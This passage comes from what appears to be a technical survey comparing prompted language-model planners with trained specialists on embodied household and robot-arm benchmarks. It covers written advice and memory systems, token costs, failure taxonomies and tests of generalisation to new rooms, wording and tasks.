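Instead of reading recordings, an agent can read conclusions drawn from them. The clearest example is *EmbodiSkill*, in which the frozen Qwen3.5-27B acts and either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash writes the advice. Ju and colleagues drew the practice tasks from ALFWorld's training set and froze the text before the test. The loop has four steps:

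1. Qwen attempts a training task with the current advice in its prompt.
2. The writer reads the log. After a success, it looks for something new to add or a better way to do something the advice already covers. After a failure, it decides whether the advice was wrong or incomplete, or whether Qwen simply did not follow it.
3. Once enough of these notes have built up, the writer edits only the passages they concern. If Qwen ignored good advice, the writer leaves that advice alone and adds a reminder to an appendix.
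4. Qwen goes back to practising with the new text, for ten rounds of revision.

| Advice in Qwen3.5-27B's prompt | Written by GPT-5.2 (%) | Written by Gemini 3 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| First draft, never revised | 73.1 | 79.9 |
| Revised without sorting the causes of failure | 78.4 | 85.8 |
| Revised with the full method | 93.3 | 87.3 |

When GPT-5.2 wrote the advice, the first draft added 12 points and revision added another 20. The advice helped most on tasks with two objects, where Qwen went from 6 successes in 17 to all 17.

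The benefit of sorting failures is less certain. Sorting added 15 points with GPT-5.2 as the writer, but with Gemini it added two tasks. Ju and colleagues also measured the test score after each revision, and it reached 93.3% during the revisions and then stayed high, so the headline figure may be the best of several measurements.

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% without any advice, so the comparison does not show that Qwen is the better planner. Ju and colleagues do not report how GPT-5.2 performs with the advice it wrote.

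Written advice helped less where the agent works from images. With advice, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's score rose from 34.7% to 52.3% on EB-Habitat and from 46.3% to 61.3% on EB-Navigation. An 8-billion-parameter version solved 2% of the long navigation tasks without advice and at most 3% with it. The smaller model probably had trouble judging distance and direction from images, which written advice is unlikely to fix.

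Two other systems collect their experience during the evaluation. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldMind, in which the agent writes down what it expects before it acts. If the result contradicts the prediction, a model writes a rule, for example that the agent must go to the destination before putting an object down. WorldMind also turns successful episodes into short workflows. On each new task, the agent retrieves the two most relevant entries, much as LLM-Planner retrieved examples.

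*BrainMem* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a log of the current episode, a record of past action sequences, a map of which objects are in which room, and written guidelines. After a failure, the agent retries the task with feedback to collect more lessons, but only the first attempt counts towards its score.

| System | Acting model | EB-ALFRED without memory (%) | EB-ALFRED with memory (%) |
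|---|---|---|---|
| WorldMind | GPT-4.1 mini | 41.2 | 49.2 |
| WorldMind | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 70.0 |
| WorldMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| BrainMem | GPT-4o | 56.3 | 75.0 |
| BrainMem | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 74.7 |
| BrainMem | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3 | 75.3 |

WorldMind's gain shrinks as the acting model gets stronger, probably because a strong model has already learned most of the rules. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gain is two tasks out of 250. BrainMem's gains are much larger. With it, GPT-4o scored 8 points above RoboAgent, the trained specialist from Xu and colleagues, which scored 67.0%. On EB-Habitat, however, BrainMem added only 4 to 8 points.

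A trained specialist learns from separate training tasks, whereas these two agents carry lessons from one test task to the next. BrainMem's agent also practises on test tasks it has failed. Its map of objects could reveal their locations if later tasks use the same rooms, though this matters less on EB-ALFRED, where the "find" skill searches for objects. I would therefore not treat BrainMem's 75% as a like-for-like win over a specialist that attempts each test task once and keeps nothing from it.

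Ren and colleagues also tested a memory that held raw recordings of successes. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45.0 with no memory, 36.0 with raw recordings and 58.9 with the full system. Recordings of loosely related tasks may mislead a weak model, much as examples from the wrong task type did in ReAct prompts. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the memory's entries with false rules, the score on basic tasks fell from 63.0 to 46.7, below the 55.3 of a ReAct agent with no memory.

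### When writing a prompt becomes training

All three of these systems count as prompted agents. But Ju and colleagues' procedure has a training set, a success signal, repeated updates and a frozen result that they test on new tasks. We can write the success rate as a function of two things,

*J*(θ, *S*) = the average success of a model with weights θ and advice *S*.

RL changes θ to raise *J* while holding *S* fixed, whereas EmbodiSkill changes *S* and holds θ fixed. Both methods can overfit to the training tasks or get worse after a bad update.

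The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where an agent can keep what it has learned: its current context, something external that it retains (such as a memory or a program), and its weights. The location affects how many resources the learning takes, how long it lasts and what a reset erases. Under that scheme, a ReAct prompt and an EmbodiSkill text belong in different categories, even though the model receives both as input.

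People can read and correct experience stored as text, and it can move between models. GPT-4.1 mini scored 41.6% on EB-Habitat without memory, 50.8% with its own memory and 54.2% with memory that GPT-3.5 Turbo had built up. Nobody could copy weights between those two models like this. However, a model may not follow what it reads, which is why Ju and colleagues needed a separate category for ignored advice.

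On ALFWorld, EmbodiSkill's result suggests that access to experience matters more than where the agent stores it. It is much less clear whether this holds for robot movement, because a good grip is hard to describe in words.

### What context and training cost

A prompt costs something every time the model reads it. The number of input tokens is roughly

(examples + history so far) × decisions per episode × number of episodes,

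while training is mostly a single payment. LMAct is the extreme case, because the model receives all the expert episodes again at every step. With a million tokens of examples and 100 steps, one test episode uses up to 100 million input tokens. Gemini 1.5 could accept prompts ten times longer, but Ruoss and colleagues stopped at a million because of the expense.

For comparison, Feng and colleagues' RL run on the smaller Qwen model took about 15 hours on two graphics processors. Suppose, for illustration, that a processor costs $3 an hour and a million input tokens cost $1. The training run then costs $90, and a single full-length LMAct episode costs $100. Providers often charge less for input repeated across calls. At a tenth of the price, nine episodes would cost as much as the training run.

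Including written advice in the prompt costs far less. A 2,000-token text over 50 steps adds 100,000 tokens, or 10 cents at the same price, so 900 episodes would cost $90. Running the practice episodes and writing the advice cost extra, but only once. Ren and colleagues found that WorldMind uses about 3,100 tokens to write each rule and 1,500 to write each workflow. After that, looking up the relevant entries takes about 3 milliseconds per step.

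Collecting the experience also costs money. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the trained policies needed 2,500 recordings, while the prompted agent needed 50, one for each task. A script can produce recordings in simulation, but on a real robot somebody usually has to guide the arm by hand or by remote control.

A good demonstration can also save tokens and time. In one run of the towel task without a video, GPT-6 Astra used 12.0 million tokens in 24.6 minutes and got about halfway. In a run with the video, it finished using 5.0 million tokens in 15.9 minutes, because it wasted fewer moves.

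Sixteen minutes is still a long time to pick up a towel. When Guo and colleagues timed their system with another model, Seed 2.1 Pro, it needed 9.7 seconds of computing and network time for every 2.1 seconds of movement, while π0.5 needed about a tenth of a second for 2.7 seconds. Putting one recording in the prompt is much less trouble than a training run if the robot will do a job only a few times, but the pauses favour a trained policy for a job it repeats all day, even if that policy succeeds somewhat less often.

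## Studies of failed episodes

A success rate shows how often an agent fails, but not what went wrong. Several research groups have sorted failures by type or tested one ability at a time. Their results help show which abilities prompted planners lack, and whether the remedy is training or something simpler.

### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and any wrong step makes the episode fail, it completes a *T*-step task with probability *p*ᵀ.

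| Steps in the task | Success at 95% per step (%) | Success at 99% per step (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66 | 92 | 26 |
| 20 | 36 | 82 | 46 |
| 40 | 13 | 67 | 54 |

A specialist with a 4-point advantage per step therefore leads by 46 points on a 20-step task. An agent has to get 99.5% of its steps right to complete 90% of such tasks.

Agents often do better than this in real episodes, because they may notice a failed step and try again. If the 95% agent always notices and gets one retry with the same odds, it fails both attempts at a step only 0.25% of the time, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 95%. Agents can also do worse, because one mistake may make the next more likely, as it does for models trained only by imitation.

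### Planning in four parts

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) splits planning into four abilities and tests 18 language models on each separately, using existing data or ordinary software for the others. The examples below come from the task of cleaning a refrigerator with a rag.

| Ability | What the model has to produce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | The conditions that must hold at the end | The refrigerator is not stained |
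| Subgoal decomposition | A sequence of intermediate states | The rag is soaked, then the refrigerator is open, then it is clean |
| Action sequencing | A sequence of actions | Grasp the rag, put it by the sink, turn on the tap, soak the rag |
| Transition modelling | What an action requires and what it changes | To soak something, the agent must hold it next to a running tap; afterwards it is soaked |

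A program then checked the plans in two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. If an action was impossible, the program gave it one of these labels:

- **Hallucination:** the action or object does not exist in the simulator, such as a sponge in a room that has only a rag.
- **Affordance error:** the object does not allow the action, such as opening a shelf.
- **Additional step:** the effect already holds, such as turning on a light that is on.
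- **Missing step:** something the action requires has never been true, such as releasing a book that the agent never picked up.
- **Wrong order:** the requirement was true earlier but no longer is, such as releasing a book that the agent has already put down.

The table shows results for action sequencing on BEHAVIOR's 100 tasks, which take 14.6 steps on average.

| Model | Plan could run to the end (%) | Plan reached the goal (%) | Missing step (%) | Wrong order (%) |
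|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 47 | 36 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 60 | 25 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 91 | 81 | 6 | 0 |

Most of the GPT-4o plans that could not run to the end left something out, such as opening a container before taking an object from it. GPT-4o almost never invented objects or tried impossible actions. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview made far fewer of these omissions, so this weakness could be reduced without training on household tasks. On VirtualHome, however, o1-preview reached the goal less often than GPT-4o (65% against 72%), and more of its plans had formatting errors or names that the simulator did not recognize.

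The models also misread goals. When asked to serve a meal, all of them put the chicken on the table, but the simulator required it to be on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" without mentioning the plate, and the models translated the phrase word by word. Some models also listed intermediate states as goals, such as an open freezer for the task of having a drink.

On BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o scored about the same at breaking a task into subgoals as at writing out the actions, and o1-preview did much worse on subgoals (57% against 81%). Asking a language model for subgoals and leaving the actions to other software therefore does not necessarily make the model's task easier.

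These tests describe the room's objects and their states in text, and the model writes the whole plan before any action runs. They measure knowledge of procedures well, but they don't test search, vision or recovery from mistakes.

### Where images matter

EmbodiedBench covers some of what those tests omit. On its robot-arm test, EB-Manipulation, GPT-4o had the highest average of the 19 models Yang and colleagues tested in early 2025, at 28.9%. It solved more than half the tasks in each of the other three environments. To find out how much the images contributed, the researchers ran GPT-4o again with text alone.

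| Test | With images (%) | Text only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED (household planning) | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| EB-Habitat (household planning) | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| EB-Navigation (small moves and turns) | 57.7 | 17.4 |
| EB-Manipulation (robot arm) | 28.9 | 16.2 |

Removing the images made no clear difference to household planning, because a planner with a "find" skill and text messages about failed actions can do most of the work without them. Navigation performance fell sharply, and GPT-4o solved none of the tasks where the target starts out of view. On the arm test, GPT-4o kept some ability because the prompt lists the objects' coordinates.

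Newer models show a similar pattern. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions about real robot scenes, and its results now include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 73.7 on long plans without images and 70.9 with them, but 27.1 on perception questions without images and 56.2 with them. The planning score is flawed, though. Human participants got only 54.5, less than most of the commercial models, probably because half of the score depends on matching the steps of a reference plan.

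Yang and colleagues also changed the prompt and the interface one part at a time, using the basic task group of each test:

- On EB-ALFRED, removing the text feedback about actions cost GPT-4o 10 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.
- With no worked examples, success on the same tasks fell to around 40%. With the default ten examples, GPT-4o scored 64% and Claude 72%.
- On EB-Manipulation, removing the numbered boxes drawn around objects lowered GPT-4o from 39.6% to 27.1% and Claude from 37.5% to 29.2%.
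- Adding images to two worked examples raised Claude's score by 16.7 points.
- Adding the images from the previous two steps made the models worse, because they confused past and present. A medium image resolution also worked better than a low or a high one.

Each group has only 48 or 50 tasks, so a change of 8 or 10 percentage points means a difference of only four or five tasks. One such result could be due to chance, but feedback and boxes helped both models.

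The researchers then sorted 110 of GPT-4o's failures by hand, 60 from EB-ALFRED and 50 from EB-Manipulation. In EB-ALFRED's household tasks, 55% were planning errors, 41% were reasoning errors and only 4% were perception errors. The most common specific problems were missing steps (23%) and invalid actions (22%). In another 17%, the model did not detect its own earlier mistake, and in 13% it stopped because it misjudged the task as complete. In EB-Manipulation's robot-arm tasks, perception errors made up 33% of failures, and the largest group, 44%, consisted of planning errors in which the model chose an inaccurate gripper position.

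The 28.9% score no longer reflects what prompted models can do with a robot arm. GPT-6 Astra solved more than half of the RoboTwin 2.0 tasks without a demonstration, although that benchmark has different tasks and a different interface. On the household tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.2% on EB-ALFRED, higher than any model in the original comparison. GPT-5.2 scored lower on EB-Habitat than the older GPT-4o had, but the two were tested in different harnesses.

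### Commercial models and a specialist, skill by skill

In *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared newer commercial models with fine-tuned ones on separate skills. Their specialist is the 8-billion-parameter open model InternVL3, trained on questions built from ALFRED recordings and from random exploration. The exploration supplies examples of failed actions, which the model has to learn to recognize and which are rare in expert recordings.

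The scores below are for test questions from ALFRED. All are percentages of correct answers except those in the second row, which measure how much the model's box overlaps the correct one.

| Skill | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | InternVL3, untrained | InternVL3, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the objects in view | 51 | 57 | 38 | 64 | 34 | 76 |
| Draw a box around the right object | 24 | 30 | 2 | 61 | 27 | 82 |
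| Tell whether the main goal is complete | 92 | 95 | 91 | 86 | 72 | 99 |
| Tell whether a subgoal is complete | 74 | 81 | 66 | 80 | 77 | 99 |
| Predict whether an action will succeed | 81 | 87 | 52 | 85 | 69 | 97 |
| Identify the action that links two images | 29 | 32 | 63 | 31 | 48 | 89 |
| Choose the next action and object | 72 | 77 | 46 | 86 | 4 | 98 |

The commercial models came closest to the specialist in recognizing a finished task. They were furthest behind in locating objects and working out what had happened between two images. They also had more trouble judging subgoals than the whole task, which matters for any method that has the model check its progress at every step.

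Some of the low scores probably come from the test format. Claude's score of 2 for drawing boxes is so low that a mismatch in how it writes coordinates seems more likely than an almost complete inability to locate objects. The untrained InternVL3 chose the right next action 4% of the time here but 70% of the time on similar questions from another simulator. The specialist was trained on a very large number of examples in the expected answer format, so its lead reflects both skill and familiarity with the format.

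Bang and colleagues tested commercial models on choosing the next action, but not on whole tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 85.8% of the time, and the specialist, a trained InternVL3, did so 98.2% of the time. Compounded over eight actions, those rates would give success rates of 29% and 86%, but another comparison in the same study shows why this projection is unsafe. A second InternVL3, trained only on the skills needed to act, chose correctly 98.5% of the time but completed 74.6% of 429 household tasks, against 83.5% for the full specialist.

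The next-action questions come from recorded situations, but an agent in a live episode also reaches situations that no recording covers, where it helps to know whether an action will work. The narrower model predicted this correctly only 63% of the time. When the researchers removed all training on action outcomes from the full version, its success rate fell by 9.3 points, even though the agent never uses those predictions directly during a task.

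They also tried a simple recovery method. If the image did not change after an action, the agent sampled ten alternatives and took the one it was most confident about. This raised success from 83.5% to 85.8%, the same rate as when the agent received the simulator's failure signals. After further RL training, the success rate with recovery was 86.5%. In all these runs, the harness supplied the subgoals and an expert did the navigation, so the scores are not comparable with those of agents that do the whole task.

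### What perfect perception would fix

A stronger test of a suspected weakness is to remove it and run the agent again. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *OPEx*, did this for vision. Their agent uses GPT-4 to plan ALFRED tasks and choose skills, while separate vision models estimate depth, identify objects and build a map. In rooms absent from training, it gave these results:

| Version | Success rate (%) |
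|---|---|
| Standard agent | 35.9 |
| Better vision models | 40.8 |
| Perfect depth and object information from the simulator | 59.4 |
| Standard agent without the separate planner | 30.6 |
| Standard agent without the module that summarises observations | 37.8 |

Perfect perception added nearly 24 points, several times the effect of removing either language-model component. This is strong evidence that vision limited this agent's performance. The agent still failed 41% of tasks with perfect information, so vision was not the only problem.

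The paper also names low-level execution as a bottleneck, but the evidence for this is weaker. Removing each of three movement rules in turn changed the success rate by no more than 1.5 points, and in two cases the agent did slightly better without the rule. A comparison with the text game ALFWorld, where the movements for each command are always carried out, is more suggestive. The agent solved 73% of tasks there, against 59.4% in the visual simulator with perfect perception. Execution may account for some of that difference, but the two tests use different sets of tasks.

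Missing knowledge also limited success in the text game. Rules learned from exploration, such as that the agent can hold only one object, raised success from 73% to 78%, and rules written by people raised it to 84%. All these results are from GPT-4, and a current model probably knows or quickly infers more of these rules.

Vision models have improved since 2024, but finding exact positions remains hard for them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied3DBench*, tested GPT-5 on simulated tabletop scenes. GPT-5 scored 88.7 out of 100 on questions such as whether a book is to the left of a toy, but 8.7 on drawing a three-dimensional box around an object. Of its errors, 36% came from connecting the instruction to the wrong object or part, and 48% from imprecise coordinates in two or three dimensions.

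The same paper compares two remedies. Giving GPT-5 extra views of the scene and asking it to reason step by step added at most 2.7 points on any of six three-dimensional tasks. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 1.3 million generated questions raised its average on the three-dimensional tasks from 40.1 to 72.5, while GPT-5 averaged 47.8 and people averaged 61.2. The training and test questions come from the same generator, which favours the trained model. Zhang and colleagues left it to later work to test whether this training helps a robot complete more tasks.

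### Sorting failures by remedy

| What goes wrong | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The planner omits steps or does not know the simulator's rules | Better prompt: worked examples and written rules | About 40% without examples against 64% and 72% with them (EB-ALFRED); 73% to 84% with human-written rules (OPEx in ALFWorld) |
| The planner repeats failed actions or picks the wrong object | Better interface: failure messages and numbered boxes | 8 to 10 points for messages, 8 to 12 for boxes (EmbodiedBench) |
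| The agent overlooks or misidentifies objects | Better perception, possibly in a separate model | 36% to 59% with perfect information (OPEx in ALFRED) |
| The model misjudges positions or the outcomes of actions | Training on the environment | 40 to 73 on three-dimensional questions (Zhang and colleagues); 75% to 83% on household tasks (Bang and colleagues) |

The first three remedies don't change the planner's weights. For household planning with ready-made skills, most recorded failures are of the first two kinds, so a good prompt and harness should close much of the gap with a specialist there. The case for training is stronger when the agent has to judge positions and physical effects from images.

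A stronger general model is another remedy, as o1-preview's results show, but some weaknesses remain. On RoboBench, GPT-5.4 scored 74.6 when the instruction stated the goal and 50.8 when the goal was only implied (for example, "I'm thirsty" as a request for a drink). Prompting models to first rewrite the request as an explicit goal did not reliably help.

Physical failures are also hard to diagnose. Luo and colleagues asked models and people what had gone wrong in a robot's movement, such as a misplaced or badly turned gripper. GPT-5.4 was right 26% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25%, and people 47%. For errors in a written plan, Gemini and people were both right 81% of the time. A method like Reflexion, which depends on the model finding the cause of a failure, should therefore work much better for correcting plans than for correcting grasps.

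### What an error label cannot prove

An error label shows where an episode failed but may not identify the cause. If an agent tries to take milk from a closed refrigerator, the label is "missing step", but the agent may not know that it has to open the door, may have misread the image as showing an open door, or may not have noticed that an earlier attempt to open it failed. A rule in the prompt would help only in the first case.

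Labels also depend on the rules for assigning them. The program that Li and colleagues used checks for faults in a fixed order and stops at the first match, so an action with two faults gets one label. It checks for impossible objects before missing steps, and a different order could change the totals.

Percentages of failures can also hide progress. Of the 47 BEHAVIOR plans from GPT-4o that could not be run to the end, 36 had missing steps (77%), compared with 6 of 9 from o1-preview (67%). The shares are similar, but o1-preview made the error one-sixth as often.

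Even an accurate figure for the share of failures caused by one type of error does not predict how much a remedy will help. In the OPEx study, the agent failed to find the object it needed in 27% of failed episodes, or about 18% of all tasks. Perfect perception raised success by nearly 24 percentage points, more than the 18 points that fixing those failures alone could have added, presumably because bad vision also caused some of the collisions and failed grasps that were labeled separately. In other cases a remedy helps less than the share suggests, because an agent that gets past one error goes on to make another.

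Most of these studies also look only at failures, and an error that is common in failed episodes may be just as common in successful ones. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues checked each of their rules against successful runs before enforcing it. To show that an error causes failure, researchers have to correct the error, keep everything else the same and run the tasks again, as OPEx did in its perception test.

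## Tests on tasks and rooms absent from training

Most of the specialists compared so far were evaluated on tests that closely resemble their training. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism of held-out tests for agents in general. A lead on such a test is weak evidence of how well a specialist would do in a setting it was not trained for.

A test can depart from the training data in several ways:

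| What is new | Example | What the agent has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Object positions | The soup can stands where another can stood in training | Finding the object by sight and reaching for it there |
| Rooms | A kitchen with a different layout | Where to search, and the procedure |
| Wording | "The round red fruit" for "an apple" | The procedure, once the agent has worked out the object |
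| Task types | "Put all the apples in the fridge" after training on one or two objects | Known skills in a new combination |
| Simulators | Other objects, commands and rules | General knowledge of household tasks |

A lower score on new tasks doesn't prove that a specialist generalizes badly, because the new tasks may simply be harder. A prompted agent can serve as the control, since nobody trained it on either set. If an agent's loss is its score on the old kind of task minus its score on the new kind, then

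new gap = old gap − (specialist's loss − prompted agent's loss).

Working this out takes four scores, and few studies report all of them.

### New rooms

Household specialists do about as well in new rooms as in familiar ones. In ALFWorld's text game, Xu and colleagues' specialist, RoboAgent, scored 92.1% in familiar rooms and 94.0% in new ones. GPT-4o also scored slightly higher in the new rooms, so they are probably no harder than the familiar ones.

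ALFWorld's rooms are so alike that a high score in new ones may reflect a good search routine more than an ability to adapt. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a program can solve the game with a fixed search order and one observed fact about each place it visits. It also reports that released RL agents mostly ignore messages that an action has failed.

The training method still makes some difference. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent trained with GiGPO and one trained with the paper's own method on the same 128 episodes in new rooms. The GiGPO agent's success rate dropped noticeably while the other agent's barely changed, leaving a gap of about 12 points.

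### RoboAgent in its own simulator and in others

Xu and colleagues trained RoboAgent only on ALFRED's training tasks, then tested the same weights on ALFWorld, on EB-ALFRED and in two simulators absent from its training. Among household specialists, RoboAgent provides the clearest evidence of how a large change from training conditions affects performance.

RoboAgent uses a single 3-billion-parameter model in six roles, each with its own prompt. Given a task such as rinsing off something for serving soup and putting it on the table, a scheduler reads the instruction and the history and calls one or more of five "capabilities".

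1. The scheduler calls exploration guidance, which suggests a likely place, such as a countertop.
2. Action decoding turns the suggestion into movement commands.
3. Object grounding checks whether the camera image shows a suitable object and draws a box around the ladle.
4. Scene description reports the ladle's state, and action decoding writes the commands for picking it up.
5. Experience summarization reports whether the commands worked and, if they failed, why.
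6. The scheduler notes the progress and starts looking for somewhere to rinse the ladle.

Training has three stages. In the first, a program splits expert recordings into searching and handling segments and rewrites them as calls to the capabilities. The simulator's internal records, such as object locations and error messages, supply the correct answers. The model then attempts the training tasks itself, and the simulator corrects its calls, as in DAgger. At this stage Xu and colleagues also vary the names of actions and the descriptions of objects so that the model does not depend on one vocabulary.

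The last stage is RL for the scheduler. GRPO gives a whole attempt one score, but here every choice *a* in a situation *s* gets its own:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = expert's expected return after *a* − expert's expected return from *s*.

The best choice scores zero and every other choice scores below zero. Training subtracts the average score of a group of sampled choices from each choice's score, so choices that score above the average get a positive signal.

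The model's practice on its own attempts helped mainly with search. On ALFWorld with camera images, it scored 44.8% after training on expert recordings, 73.1% after the second stage and 77.6% after RL. On EB-ALFRED, where a ready-made skill does the searching, it scored 62.0%, 64.3% and 67.0% at the same three points.

| Test | Simulator | RoboAgent (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
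| ALFWorld, text, new rooms | Text game based on ALFRED | 94.0 | 83.6 | not listed |
| ALFWorld, images | Same as in training | 77.6 | 24.0 | not listed |
| EB-ALFRED | Same as in training | 67.0 | 56.3 | 67.7 |
| EB-Habitat | New | 22.3 | 59.0 | 58.7 |

RoboAgent scored 45 points lower on EB-Habitat than on EB-ALFRED, while GPT-4o scored 3 points higher. The specialist went from leading GPT-4o by 11 points to trailing it by 37. Claude's score fell by 9 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 6, so the Habitat tasks may be a little harder, but not by enough to explain RoboAgent's drop.

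The other new simulator was VirtualHome, with tasks from the LoTa-WAH benchmark. RoboAgent reached 22.1% of the subgoals, compared with 37.4% for GPT-4 and 36.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Better training on ALFRED brought almost no benefit in Habitat. Xu and colleagues list two other specialists trained on ALFRED data. The three models scored 35.6%, 55.3% and 67.0% on EB-ALFRED, but 20.0%, 22.0% and 22.3% on EB-Habitat.

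The comparison favors the prompted models in one respect, because EmbodiedBench's worked examples presumably showed them what Habitat's commands look like. Xu and colleagues give no EB-Habitat score for their model before training, so the ALFRED data may have helped a little.

### New instructions and new types of task

EB-Habitat draws its tasks from Language Rearrangement, a benchmark that Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*. Their agent, LLaRP, contains a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. RL trains only the small modules that turn camera images into input for the model and turn its output into a choice among 70 skills.

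LLaRP was trained on 150,000 instructions and then tested on 1,000 new tasks in houses it had not seen. Most of the trained agents in the study scored almost 100% when only the houses were new, but LLaRP's score fell to 42% when the instructions were new too.

| Agent | All new tasks (%) | New wording (%) | New behavior (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaRP | 42 | 38 | 45 |
| Small recurrent network that reads the instruction through a language model | 25 | 23 | 28 |
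| ChatGPT, prompted | 22 | 21 | 23 |
| LLaRP's design, with no pretraining | 17 | 16 | 18 |

LLaRP scored 1.7 times as high as the next-best agent. The version without pretraining did worse than ChatGPT, so much of LLaRP's ability on new tasks came from the language model's general knowledge, which prompted agents also use. ChatGPT planned without images, so its 22% score underestimates what prompting could do even in 2023.

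The "new wording" tests included requests that didn't name the object, such as asking for a sweet and healthy snack, which may be why they were no easier than the tests of new behavior. More training could recover some of the lost performance. LLaRP had done badly on tasks that involved moving three objects instead of one or two, but it solved nearly all of them after training on 10,000 episodes of that type.

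Bang and colleagues used the same benchmark to test separate skills. They tuned the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 on ALFRED, matched the names of actions and objects across the two datasets, and gave the model questions from Language Rearrangement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except for boxes, where it shows overlap with the correct box.

| Skill | InternVL3, untrained | Tuned on ALFRED | Tuned on Language Rearrangement | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
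|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the objects in view | 29 | 27 | 87 | 35 | 46 |
| Draw a box around the right object | 9 | 58 | 93 | 12 | 60 |
| Tell whether the goal is complete | 75 | 87 | 100 | 87 | 95 |
| Predict whether an action will succeed | 48 | 78 | 100 | 63 | 82 |
| Identify the action that links two images | 13 | 48 | 50 | 28 | 30 |
| Choose the next action and object | 70 | 77 | 99 | 88 | 97 |

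Tuning on ALFRED improved the model on five of the six skills in the Language Rearrangement questions, so part of what it learned does transfer. But this specialist had beaten every commercial model at every skill on ALFRED's own questions, and on the new ones Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it at all but one. In choosing the next action, the specialist fell from 98% to 77%, while Gemini rose from 86% to 97% and GPT-5 from 72% to 88%. The new questions were easier for the prompted models, so difficulty can't explain the specialist's drop. Bang and colleagues did not run any complete Language Rearrangement tasks.

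### The same household tasks in other words

Prompted models also have weaknesses when the wording of instructions changes. In *Revisiting ALFRED*, Jang (2025) reviewed the benchmark's crowdsourced instructions with help from OpenAI's o1-preview. In one validation set, 176 of the 820 instructions named the wrong object, for example a potato where the demonstration used an egg. Jang wrote corrected instructions and produced variants of each.

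The planners in this study had 14 worked examples and wrote a complete plan without image input. The simulator moved the agent directly to any place the plan named, so the study tested only language and procedure. Llama ran on half of the tasks.

| Instructions | GPT-4o (%) | o1-preview (%) | Llama 3.1, 70 billion (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 75.2 | 69.7 | 61.4 | 58.7 |
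| Different verbs | 71.5 | 66.9 | 56.9 | 54.1 |
| Different names for objects and places | 69.7 | 70.6 | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| Background sentence, then an indirect request | 58.7 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 39.4 |
| Indirect request alone | 19.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.9 |
| Korean | 59.6 | 69.7 | 51.4 | 48.6 |

An indirect request might ask the agent to put a cloth in "the usual spot", after a sentence explaining that cloths go in the bathtub basin. GPT-4o scored 16 points lower on such requests, and also 16 points lower on instructions translated into Korean, although o1-preview lost nothing in Korean. With about 250 instructions, the small drops for synonyms could be chance. Removing the background sentence leaves the agent without information it needs, so the low scores in that row reflect missing facts more than poor understanding.

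Jang tested no trained specialist, so the closest substitute is the task groups in EB-ALFRED. Compared with basic instructions, RoboAgent did much worse when the instruction named an object indirectly but slightly better when it described the object's appearance. GPT-4o did worse on both. The varied object descriptions in RoboAgent's training may have prepared it for descriptions of appearance. If so, a specialist can cope with new wording when its training data contain enough variety of the right kind.

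### LIBERO-PRO and memorized movements

Robot policies show the clearest signs of memorization. LIBERO is a widely used benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as putting a named grocery item in a basket. It tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on, with the same instructions, objects and goals, and changes only the starting positions slightly. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the requested task or the surroundings.

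Three vision-language-action models (VLAs) that scored above 90% on the LIBERO benchmark fell to as low as 0% when positions or tasks changed. In one test the researchers removed the target object, and the robot still reached for the place where it had been. In another they replaced the instruction with random letters, and the robot made almost the same movement as before.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that leave the correct movement the same, such as a new color, from changes that require a different movement, such as two objects trading places. Policies usually still succeed after the first kind of change. One trained policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) averaged 51%, but it scored 93% with new wording and 72% with altered objects, compared with 18% with swapped positions and 21% with a new task.

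Chen, Hou and colleagues trace the failures to the training data. LIBERO's demonstrations pair each instruction with a narrow family of movements, so a policy can fit the data perfectly by using the instruction to look up a movement, without working out what the present scene requires. They labeled 381 runs of π0.5 under changed conditions, and 69% followed a behavior familiar from training, while only 4% collapsed into aimless movement. The policy did use its camera, since it could follow an object that had moved 10 cm, but when objects had traded places, it often went for whatever now stood in the old position.

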